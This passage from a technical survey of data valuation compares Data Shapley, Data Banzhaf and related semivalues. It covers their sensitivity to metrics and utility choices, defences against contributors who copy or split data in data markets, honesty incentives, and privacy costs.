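| Data set | Data Shapley | Beta Shapley (4,1) | Data Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | −0.17 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | −0.44 | 0.87 |

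On the Credit data set, examples that rank high under accuracy tend to rank low under F1 with Data Shapley, but not with Data Banzhaf. Data Banzhaf's rankings change less between the two measures on every data set except Pol.

Data Banzhaf's advantage does not extend to all metrics. Log loss scores predicted probabilities instead of final decisions. On five of the eight data sets, the correlation between values computed with accuracy and values computed with log loss was lower for Data Banzhaf than for Data Shapley. On the CPU data set, it was −0.53 for Data Banzhaf and 0.55 for Data Shapley.

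The estimates may also be weaker for Data Banzhaf than for the other two. Tamine and colleagues stopped each random order once ten additions had left the score unchanged. With 50 test examples, accuracy can change only in steps of two percentage points, so many orders may have ended early. About 95% of Data Banzhaf's weight falls on coalitions of 40 to 59 examples, which orders that ended early would not have reached.

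### Examples as points, metrics as directions

Tamine and colleagues explain the disagreements with a picture. Let λ be the share of test cases that the model correctly predicts as positive, γ the share that it predicts as positive at all, and π the share that really are positive. Then

accuracy = 1 − π + 2λ − γ

F1 = 2λ / (π + γ)

Treating λ and γ as utility functions gives each example two values, which are the coordinates of a point. By linearity, the example's value under accuracy is twice the first coordinate minus the second, so ordering the points along the direction (2, −1) ranks the examples by their value under accuracy. F1 is a ratio, so Tamine and colleagues replace it with a linear approximation around a model that never predicts "positive". This gives the direction (1, 0), about 27 degrees from the direction for accuracy.

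Suppose example P is at (0.02, 0.05) and Q is at (0.01, 0.01). Under accuracy their values are −0.01 and 0.01, so Q ranks first. In the F1 direction their values are 0.02 and 0.01, so P ranks first. P makes models predict "positive" more often, and three-fifths of those extra predictions are wrong. These mistakes lower P's value under accuracy but don't affect it under the approximated F1.

The approximation exaggerates the difference for good models. Around a model with an F1 score of f, the same calculation gives the direction (2, −f). At f = 0.8, F1 and accuracy are only about 5 degrees apart. The two metrics differ most for poor models, which are common in very small coalitions. This may be one reason Data Shapley and Beta Shapley are less steady than Data Banzhaf.

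Tamine and colleagues set each model's cutoff so that it would predict "positive" for a fixed share of cases. If this had kept γ constant on the test cases, the formulas imply that accuracy and F1 would both rise in a straight line with λ, and the two rankings would be identical. The low correlations imply that γ still varied between models.

### The robustness score

Changing the metric turns the direction. Two examples swap places in the ranking when the direction becomes perpendicular to the line between their points. For each starting direction, the robustness score uses the smallest angle, turning either way, at which p pairs have swapped. The score is the average of this angle over all starting directions, divided by 45 degrees, the largest possible average, which occurs when all the points lie on one line.

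One hundred examples form 4,950 pairs, so 500 swaps lower the Kendall correlation by about 0.2. On Credit, the score for 500 swaps is 0.084 for Data Shapley and 0.82 for Data Banzhaf. The average turn is therefore about 4 degrees for Data Shapley and 37 degrees for Data Banzhaf, whose points lie almost on a single line.

Points line up when examples that add more to λ also add proportionally more to γ. Tamine and colleagues prove that, if contributions at different coalition sizes are uncorrelated, a semivalue's points line up better when its weight falls on sizes where contributions to λ and γ are strongly correlated. On the Titanic dataset, this correlation is strongest at the middle sizes, which favours Data Banzhaf. On the Breast dataset, it is about equally strong at all sizes, and the three semivalues behave alike.

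The score averages over every direction, including some that nobody would use, such as rewarding positive predictions whether or not they are right. On Pol, Data Banzhaf has a higher score than Data Shapley (0.19 against 0.09), although its rankings under accuracy and F1 agree less. Someone choosing between two metrics learns more by comparing the two rankings directly, which takes no extra training.

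The same applies when the utility is a deliberate compromise, as when a developer scores a language model on a weighted average of helpfulness and harmlessness. By linearity, an example's value is the same weighted average of its two separate values. The developer can therefore work out which examples would be most valuable under different weights before retraining on them.

### Choices that the learning task leaves open

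Diehl and Wilson consider smaller decisions, which can change the values without changing the model anyone would deploy. They describe three sources of ambiguity.

One is how to treat coalitions too small for the algorithm, as in their regression with 100 input variables. The software package behind OpenDataVal ignores coalitions of fewer than five examples by default, whatever the algorithm or data set, which users can easily overlook.

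Semivalues also depend on the scale of the score. Squared error and its square root rank any two models the same way, as does any other strictly increasing transformation of squared error. But semivalues use the differences between scores, which these transformations can change.

The last is how bad one kind of error is relative to the other. A medical test's net benefit is its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate times p/(1−p), where p expresses how bad a false positive is. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the weight of false positives from 1 to 1.5, and doctors may disagree about which value in that range is right.

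Two of these choices affect the values in the three-example game. The analyst might decide that a single example is too little to train on and give it the same utility as no data. Or the analyst might replace the score with revenue in thousands of dollars, where a score of 0.2 earns 1, 0.6 earns 2, and 0.7 earns 100 because clinics will buy the model only at that score.

| Utility function | Data Shapley: A and B each | Data Shapley: C | Leave-one-out: A and B each | Leave-one-out: C |
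|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.283 | 0.133 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Single examples count as no data | 0.217 | 0.267 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Revenue | 17.2 | 65.7 | 0 | 98 |

Either change moves C from last place to first under Data Shapley, though the full model and its score remain the same.

Diehl and Wilson measured such effects on three classification and two regression tasks. They varied the minimum coalition size up to a tenth of the data, switched between squared error and its root, and tried 100 values of p between 0.5 and 0.6. They scaled Data Shapley payouts so that the average example received one unit. On the credit data, changing the minimum coalition size could move the median example's payout by about five units, and some payouts by up to 15.

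Values can move this much because the average value is tiny. If 1,000 examples together raise accuracy by 30 percentage points, the average value is 0.03 points. An example that lowers accuracy by an average of one point at each of the 100 smallest coalition sizes loses 0.1 points of value, more than three times the average value. Assigning those coalitions the utility of no data removes that loss. Some of the measured range is probably sampling error, since Diehl and Wilson compared the highest and lowest of their estimated values.

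The rankings also changed. Data Banzhaf was much more stable than Data Shapley when the minimum size changed, as expected given how little weight it puts on small coalitions. It was about as unstable as Data Shapley under the other two choices. With a filter that drops the lowest-valued 10% of examples, between 2% and 5% of all examples were kept under some of the analyst's choices and dropped under others. In a set of 1,000, that is 20 to 50 examples, compared with the 100 that the filter drops.

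### How a valuer could exploit the choice

A market operator who wants to favour certain contributors can try several utility functions and publish the one that pays them most. This is hard to detect because each function has a reasonable justification. The structure of semivalues also means that trying several functions takes little extra computation.

Semivalues are linear in the performance measure, so when the penalty for errors varies, a group's total value is its total for true positives minus p/(1−p) times its total for false positives. This is a straight line in p/(1−p), so the best choice for the group is always at one end of the permitted range. The operator needs only two sets of values to find it.

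If there are two acceptable ways to treat small coalitions at each of 100 sizes, they combine into about 10³⁰ utility functions. The operator needs only 100 comparisons to choose among them, because a group's total is a sum with a separate part for each coalition size, and the operator can pick the better treatment for each size separately.

Leave-one-out does not depend on the choices about small coalitions, because it uses only the full set and the sets that lack one example. Its ranking also stays the same under any increasing transformation of the score, because it ranks examples by how badly the model does without them, and the transformation keeps those scores in order. In the table above, C stays first throughout, but its value rises from 0.1 to 98. Because the values can change, payments in proportion to them could also change in other cases. Leave-one-out is still sensitive to the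 test set and the cost of errors, and it still gives A and B a value of zero. It needs few training runs, so a valuer can easily try many alternatives, whether to check the result honestly or to search for a preferred one.

Diehl and Wilson suggest agreement among the people affected, records of how the valuer chose the utility function, and rules that limit which functions are acceptable. If the parties fix the utility function before anyone computes values, the valuer can no longer search for a favourable one. The choice may still be arbitrary, but nobody has made it to benefit a known person.

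### Is dependence on the task a fault?

A defender of semivalues can reply that values should depend on the task, as Ghorbani and Zou said from the start. This explains some of the disagreement between accuracy and F1. A hospital that mainly wants to find sick patients has a reason to prefer F1, and it should place more value on records that help find them. A negative correlation between the two rankings then means that the metrics reward different things, and neither ranking has to be wrong.

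The reply is weaker when the user has no reason to prefer either metric. Tamine and colleagues give the example of a classifier for dogs and cats, where accuracy, F1 and several other scores are all defensible. They argue that if these scores produce very different rankings, semivalues are not a reliable guide for that data set.

A hospital's needs determine how the performance measure should weigh missed diagnoses, but not how an algorithm should behave when trained on a tiny coalition, such as three patients. They only partly determine the scale of the score. Revenue would settle the scale if someone could estimate it for every possible model, including models far too weak to sell. Without such an estimate, an analyst can at least repeat the valuation under several specifications. Diehl and Wilson praise a study of chest X-rays for repeating its valuation with other models and test sets.

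### Averaging over the other data

A record's Data Shapley value also depends on the other records in the set. Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020), in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, remove part of this dependence. Their Distributional Shapley value is a record's average Data Shapley value over data sets of size m, where the other m − 1 records are independent draws from some distribution. It equals the average amount the record adds to a set of such draws whose size is picked at random from 0 to m − 1.

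In the three-example game, A and B are one kind of record and C is another. Suppose each draw gives the first kind with probability 2/3, and m = 3. A record like A adds 0.6 when there is no other data. It adds 0.5 to a single record only if that record is like C, for an average of 0.167, and 0.5 to two records only if both are like C, for an average of 0.056. Its value is (0.6 + 0.167 + 0.056)/3 = 0.274, and the value of C is 0.104. If the probability of the first kind is 1/3 instead, the value of A rises to 0.385. The value therefore depends on the population, though no longer on one particular data set.

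The values satisfy efficiency only on average. The expected value of a randomly drawn record is 1/m of the expected utility of a random data set. For the actual set of A, B and C, the values in the first case add up to 0.652, not 0.7.

Ghorbani and colleagues prove two stability results, one of which bounds the difference in value between two similar records. If replacing one record in a set of k with another at distance d changes the utility by at most c·d/k, then for datasets of m records the two records' values differ by at most c·d·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)/m, which is 0.0075·c·d for m = 1,000. The bound is useful because typical values are also of order 1/m.

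The result for two different populations is much weaker. Under the same assumption, a record's values in the two populations differ by at most about 2cW, where W is the distance between the populations, measured as how far records must move, on average, to turn one into the other. This bound does not shrink as m grows, although the values do. With m = 1,000 and utilities between 0 and 1, the average value is at most 0.001, so for c = 1 the bound is of little use unless W is below about 0.0005.

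### A broker's prices

The intended application is for a broker to sell records to buyers who keep their own data private. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on four data sets. Each buyer held 100 or 500 records, and the broker offered the same number. The broker's Distributional Shapley values generally ranked the offered records much as Data Shapley did on the buyer's combined data, with a rank correlation of about 0.6 in the weaker cases. The total values from the two methods were also roughly equal. In one data set, buyers who added the broker's highest-priced records first gained accuracy about as fast as those who used their own values.

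Despite this agreement, the prices can still be unfair to the buyer. Suppose a buyer's 500 records give 80% accuracy, adding another 500 similar records raises it to 82%, and guessing gives 50%. Data Shapley divides the 32 points above guessing equally between the two halves on average, so the purchased half is valued at 16 points even though it raises the buyer's accuracy by only 2.

Ghorbani and colleagues also sped up the calculation in two ways. They sampled small data sets more often than large ones, and they calculated values for only some of the records and predicted the rest by regression. With both shortcuts, they valued 50,000 CIFAR-10 images about 500 times faster than with their basic method.

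For linear regression, Kwon, Rivas and Zou (2020), in *Efficient Computation and Analysis of Distributional Shapley Values*, found a formula that needs no retraining. It shows which records help. Let e be a record's distance from the true line, σ² the variance of ordinary noise, and h a measure of how unusual its input is compared with the coalition's. With ordinary least squares, the record's expected contribution has the same sign as

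(2 + h)·σ² − e²

A record with a common input therefore helps if its squared error is below about twice the noise variance. If the noise is normally distributed, about 16% of such records exceed this threshold even though nobody made a mistake in collecting them, so a negative value is weak evidence that a record is wrong.

### Contributors who send fresh samples

Distributional Shapley holds the valued record fixed and averages over the other records. Jia and Pei estimate the variance of each value as well as its average because, in their hospital example, the contributor's own data also vary.

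In their small example, three contributors have estimated values of 2.5, 2.0 and 4.5 in one request and 2.0, 3.5 and 2.5 in the next. Their averages are 2.25, 2.75 and 3.5, and their variances are 0.125, 1.125 and 2. The third contributor has the highest average but comes second in the later request, so a single request would be a poor basis for a long contract.

Measuring the variance requires many batches, which hospitals may not want to release. Jia and Pei therefore draw one pool of records from each contributor and create further batches by resampling it. They tested this on wine-quality data with ten contributors and a limit of 2,500 records. The limit allowed only four requests with fresh batches but 200 with pooling. With 100 random orders per request, the variance of the estimated averages fell from 0.00035 to 0.000015.

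Pooling cannot correct for an unrepresentative pool. With 1,000 orders per request, increasing the number of resampled requests from 50 to 200 did not improve the averages. For the same number of requests, fresh batches generally gave steadier results than resampling on the wine data.

### Values among very many contributors

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, study how one owner's Shapley value changes as more owners join. They keep that owner's data fixed, draw the other owners from a common population, and assume that the utility is a smooth function of the average features of the pooled records.

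Let the owner have n records and the others n̄ on average. When the owner joins k others, the pooled average moves towards the owner's own average by a fraction of about n/(k·n̄). Let c be the change in utility for the whole distance from the population's average to the owner's, at the rate that applies near the population's average. The owner then contributes about (n/n̄)·c/k. Averaging over all coalition sizes for I owners gives

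φ ≈ (n/n̄) · c · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(I−1)) / I

With 1,000 owners and c = 0.1, the data of an owner with twice the average number of records has a value of about 0.0015. If c is not zero, the value shrinks in proportion to (log I)/I.

The number c can be negative, and its average over owners, weighted by number of records, is zero. The formula gives positive values to owners whose data differ from the population in a useful direction and negative values to those whose data differ in a harmful one. An owner with perfectly typical data has c = 0, and the formula doesn't capture whatever value those data still have. Other size weights would change the factor that multiplies n·c, but not the order of the owners. With enough owners, the main semivalues should agree in this model on how to rank those whose n·c clearly differs.

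The formula may need a very large number of owners to be accurate. With I owners, its error is of order 1/I, but its relative error shrinks only like 1/log I, so halving the relative error can take an increase from 100 owners to 10,000. In a synthetic test with up to 3,500 owners, estimates of the Shapley value from three methods moved closer to the formula as owners joined.

The result also means that the absolute error of those estimates must shrink faster than (log I)/I, because the value itself shrinks to zero. For permutation sampling, the proof requires the number of random orders to grow faster than I²/(log I)², which is about 21,000 for 1,000 owners. In the test, permutation sampling improved faster than this worst-case analysis predicts, because the owner's contributions to large coalitions varied little. Tamine and colleagues used a simple function of the average features as the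 utility in that test, and their proof does not cover models with complex training procedures.

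## Copied examples and payment to contributors

The calculations so far assumed a fixed training set. But when values determine payments, contributors have a reason to change what they submit, and the easiest change is to submit the same data twice.

### Selling the same record twice

Suppose a market starts with only A and C. A adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.5 if C is already there. Data Shapley and Data Banzhaf both average these two numbers, so A's value is 0.55. The same calculation for C gives 0.15. A's owner then opens a second account and submits B, a copy of A, which changes the values without improving the model.

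| Semivalue | A's owner, A only | A's owner, A and B | C before | C after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta Shapley (4,1) | 0.58 | 0.933 | 0.18 | 0.167 |
| Data Shapley | 0.55 | 0.567 | 0.15 | 0.133 |
| Data Banzhaf | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| Beta Shapley (1,4) | 0.52 | 0.213 | 0.12 | 0.107 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Under Data Shapley, only the first copy to arrive in a random order earns anything. With k copies, counting the original, C arrives before all of them with probability 1/(k+1), so the copies together earn 0.6 − 0.1/(k+1). As k grows, their total rises towards 0.6, the score of A alone, and C's value falls towards 0.1. The first extra copy adds the most, about 0.017.

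Data Banzhaf has a simple general formula. Let φ be the record's value before copying, and assume that a second copy never changes the utility. Each copy then contributes only when the other k − 1 copies are absent. Every example joins on the toss of a fair coin, so this happens with probability 1/2ᵏ⁻¹. The coalition of other people's examples is as random as before, so the average contribution in those cases is still φ. Each copy is therefore worth φ/2ᵏ⁻¹, and together they earn

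k · φ / 2ᵏ⁻¹

Under the Banzhaf value, a contributor earns the same total for two copies of an example as for one, three quarters as much for three, and half as much for four. Under a weighted Banzhaf value with inclusion probability t, k copies earn k(1−t)ᵏ⁻¹ times as much as one, so a second copy raises the total whenever t is below one half. Weights that favour small coalitions help to find label errors, but they also reward copying.

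The Banzhaf result applies to the values themselves. If the market instead divides a fixed sum in proportion to those values, A's owner receives 78.6% of the sum with one copy and 81.5% with two, because C's value has fallen. A third copy brings the share back to 78.6%, and further copies reduce it.

### Payments that resist replication

*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) describes a market in which each seller supplies one column of data, such as a shop's record of passing customers. Buyers pay for the improvement in their predictions. If two sellers offer identical columns, each has a Shapley value of one half. If one of them submits the column again, that seller's share rises to two thirds.

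If the sellers in this example are anonymous, the market operator cannot tell whether the third column came from an existing seller or a new one. To pay out the full amount, the operator must therefore pay a third for each of the three identical columns. Agarwal and colleagues prove that no market with anonymous sellers can both pay out the full amount (efficiency) and keep sellers from gaining by copying their data (robustness to replication).

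Their rule gives up efficiency by multiplying each Shapley value by exp(−λ × total similarity to the other columns), where the similarity between two columns runs from 0 to 1. The guarantee assumes that copies do not change the model's accuracy, and it uses λ = ln 2, which halves a column's payment for each exact copy of it in the market. With λ = 1, duplicating a column in the example reduces the copying seller's payment from 0.184 to 0.090 and the honest seller's from 0.184 to 0.045, so a seller willing to take a loss can hurt a rival more.

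Agarwal and colleagues state that the other Shapley axioms still hold, but symmetry can fail. Suppose two columns equal the yes-or-no answer the buyer wants to predict, and a third is always the opposite. All three are perfectly predictive, but the third has a cosine similarity of zero with the others, so it isn't penalized.

*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) looks for robust rules that don't require measuring similarity. It assumes that copies add nothing once one of them is present, and that returns diminish in the same sense as in Chi and colleagues' guarantee. Under these assumptions, copying harms the market only if it moves the owner's weight towards small coalitions of other contributors. With only A and C, Data Shapley gives a weight of 1/2 to A's contribution without C and 1/2 to its contribution with C.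 After A's owner adds the copy B, the combined weights for A and B are 2/3 without C and 1/3 with C.

Their precise condition is that adding any number of copies must not raise the total weight on coalitions of at most s other contributors, for every size s. Data Banzhaf and leave-one-out meet this condition, but Data Shapley does not. Han and colleagues also propose a Robust Shapley value, which reduces the weight of each small coalition to that of a middle-sized one. With three examples, the total weights on coalitions of zero, one and two other examples are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3. These sum to less than one, so the Robust Shapley value does not satisfy efficiency and undervalues an example that always adds the same amount.

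In tests with neural networks on three data sets, the copier's share of all payments grew under Data Shapley but not under Data Banzhaf or Robust Shapley. Training noise made leave-one-out payments erratic. Average contributions fell as coalitions grew, as the theory requires, but this does not prove that returns diminish for every pair of coalitions. Slightly altering k + 1 copies, instead of leaving them identical, gains their owner at most (k + 1)ε if each altered copy adds at most ε to a coalition that already contains another copy.

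A market can also guard against copied data by changing the underlying game instead of the payment rule. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) describes a market in which every party both buys and sells. This arrangement, together with new utility functions, makes the payments robust to replication.

### Splitting data among false names

Copying pays under Data Shapley when data substitute for one another. When they complement one another, splitting pays instead. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, give an example with two owners whose data are useless apart and worth 1 together. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one owner divides their data between two accounts, and the model needs both parts, there are three essential players with 1/3 each, and that owner collects 2/3. (Submitting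 a full copy would have lowered the owner's total to 1/3.)

In this example, Data Banzhaf pays the owner the same total for two accounts as for one, and less for three or more, but splitting data can raise the payment in other cases. Suppose a single owner's data are worth 1, any two thirds of the data are worth as much as the whole, and one third alone is worth nothing. If the owner divides the data equally among three accounts, each part adds 1 when exactly one of the other two is present, which has probability 1/2. The owner's Banzhaf total therefore rises from 1 to 1.5.

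Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to value clusters of records instead of accounts. The market clusters records that look like copies, keeps a representative of each cluster for the calculation, and computes a semivalue with the clusters as players. In the three-example game, A and B form one cluster worth 0.55, and C gets 0.15, as before the copying.

Clustering does not preserve symmetry between individual records. If A, B and C all had the same effect on performance but only A and B looked alike, C would get half the credit and the other two a quarter each. Mistakes in the grouping therefore cost honest contributors money. In tests on synthetic data, attackers who submitted copies or near copies earned 1.74 times their honest payment under Data Shapley and 0.96 times under clustering.

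Similarity between records cannot reveal that two accounts with different data have the same owner, so the market needs other evidence, such as identity checks. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) studies this kind of split under the name "shell company attack". Its illustration starts with two groups of 100 examples from the same distribution and divides the second among up to four subgroups. A fee per account also helps, because each extra account adds less gain than the one before. In the three-example game, a fee worth more than 0.017 would make even the first copy unprofitable under Data Shapley.

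### Placing originals before copies

None of these rules protects A's owner from a stranger who submits B. Under Data Banzhaf, symmetry would give the stranger half of the 0.55. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drops symmetry but keeps efficiency, linearity and the null player axiom. It averages only over orders in which originals arrive before copies. Numerical weights can also place less trusted contributors later, where they join larger coalitions.

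If A must come before B, three orders remain: ABC, ACB and CAB. With equal weights, A gets (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.5)/3 = 0.567, C gets 0.133 and B gets 0, so the stranger earns nothing. But A's owner still gains by submitting B, because excluding the orders with B before A makes A more likely to come before C.

*Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by placing contributions in ordered groups. Examples in the first group share that group's utility, and examples in each later group share only the utility their group adds. With A and C in the first group and B in the second, the values are 0.55, 0.15 and 0. Symmetry then holds only within a group. The priority-aware value gives the same result if C must also come before B.

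The table shows the values after A's owner submits B. The similarity penalty uses λ = ln 2 and treats C as completely unlike A and B.

| Rule | A's owner | C | Total | Axiom given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Banzhaf | 0.55 | 0.125 | 0.675 | Efficiency |
| Robust Shapley | 0.367 | 0.1 | 0.467 | Efficiency |
| Similarity penalty | 0.283 | 0.133 | 0.417 | Efficiency, sometimes symmetry |
| Clusters | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.7 | Symmetry |
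| A before B | 0.567 | 0.133 | 0.7 | Symmetry |
| Ordered groups | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.7 | Symmetry |

Both ordering rules depend on reliable records of which data came first. If a copier registers before the original owner, the same rule gives everything to the copier instead of the owner. Burnat and Davidson point out that calculating the priority-aware value does not verify a claimed history.

In May 2026, Lee and colleagues generalised their rule to uncertain evidence by making doubtful orders less likely instead of forbidding them. If orders with B before A are a third as likely as those with A before B, A gets 0.425 and B gets 0.142. They regard the strength of this penalty as the evaluator's preference and recommend reporting values for a range of strengths, although paying contributors requires choosing one.

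### Making honest submission the best strategy

*Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the semivalue and changes the utility function. It uses a Bayesian model, which starts with a probability for each possible setting of its parameters and updates these probabilities as data arrive. The utility is how much training increases the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a hidden validation set.

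A coin example shows why duplicating data lowers the value a contributor can expect. Suppose the model initially treats every possible bias as equally likely, and a contributor has seen one head. An honest report raises the model's probability of another head to 2/3, which matches the contributor's own belief. Reporting the head three times raises it to 4/5. If the validation set is one further toss, the contributor expects a value of 0.057 from the honest report and 0.008 from the inflated one. The inflated report is worth less because the copies make the model overconfident, and the logarithm gives confident mistakes a large penalty.

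Sim and colleagues prove that contributors maximise their expected semivalue by submitting honestly if everyone agrees on the model and its starting probabilities, the hidden validation data follow that model, and each contributor believes that the others' data do too. The last condition makes honesty an equilibrium, meaning that it is each contributor's best response when everyone else is honest. The proof also allows each contributor only one submission, so it does not cover the second account in the copying example.

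With Shapley weights and a hidden validation set, this method still satisfies all four axioms, but it restricts the choice of utility, since accuracy, for instance, may not strictly reward honesty. The proof covers payments that multiply the values by a number fixed in advance. It does not cover dividing a fixed revenue in proportion to the values, because each contributor's submission then changes the sum by which the values are divided.

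If no separate validation set exists, the market can hold out part of each contributor's data for validation. It must score each contributor only on data held out from the others, since contributors could otherwise raise their rewards by making the two parts of their own data fit each other. This weakens symmetry, because two equally useful contributors are scored on different data.

The main experiments each had three contributors. One of them tried submitting its data honestly, withholding half of it, submitting three copies, and adding errors in three different ways. Honesty gave the highest average Shapley value on every data set. With enough noise added to the validation answers, however, withholding or corrupting data could earn a higher value than honesty.

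### What valuation costs contributors in privacy

A buyer has to see data before valuing them, so people whose data turn out to be worth nothing have disclosed them without payment. Mesana, Caporossi and Gambs (2025) call this a hidden cost in *Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure*.

They measure the privacy loss with differential privacy, which limits what a noisy release can reveal about a record. With a privacy budget of ε, any release is at most e^ε times as likely for one record as for another. In their simulation, a union of contributors holds Yelp reviews and releases noisy versions of them, using ε = 1 per review in each round. The buyer averages the versions to remove the noise, estimates Data Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour model, and selects the best reviews for predicting which reviews readers find helpful.

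The buyer could reach the target accuracy with as few as 10% of the reviews, but had to query all of them to find out which ones. Selecting 60% took about 25 rounds, which used up a privacy budget of 25 for every contributor, including the 40% whose reviews the buyer rejected. Since e²⁵ is about 70 billion, the formal guarantee then offers no meaningful protection. The values can also leak information, as the membership attacks on nearest-neighbour values showed.

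Mesana and colleagues argue for a minimum dividend to every member of the union, whatever their Shapley value. This violates the null player axiom, because it pays members for disclosure as well as for contribution. The simulation does not show how large the dividend should be.

### From proposals to payments

Diehl and Wilson show how a valuer could choose a utility function to favour certain contributors. They also list proposed uses of semivalues, including royalties for generated content, revenue from health data, and credit in federated learning, where parties train a shared model without pooling their data. The rules for resisting copies are based on proofs, benchmark data and simulations rather than on how sellers behave in a working market. Google's pilot does pay publishers, but its formula is undisclosed, so outsiders cannot tell whether it resembles a semivalue or whether copying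 would raise a publisher's income.
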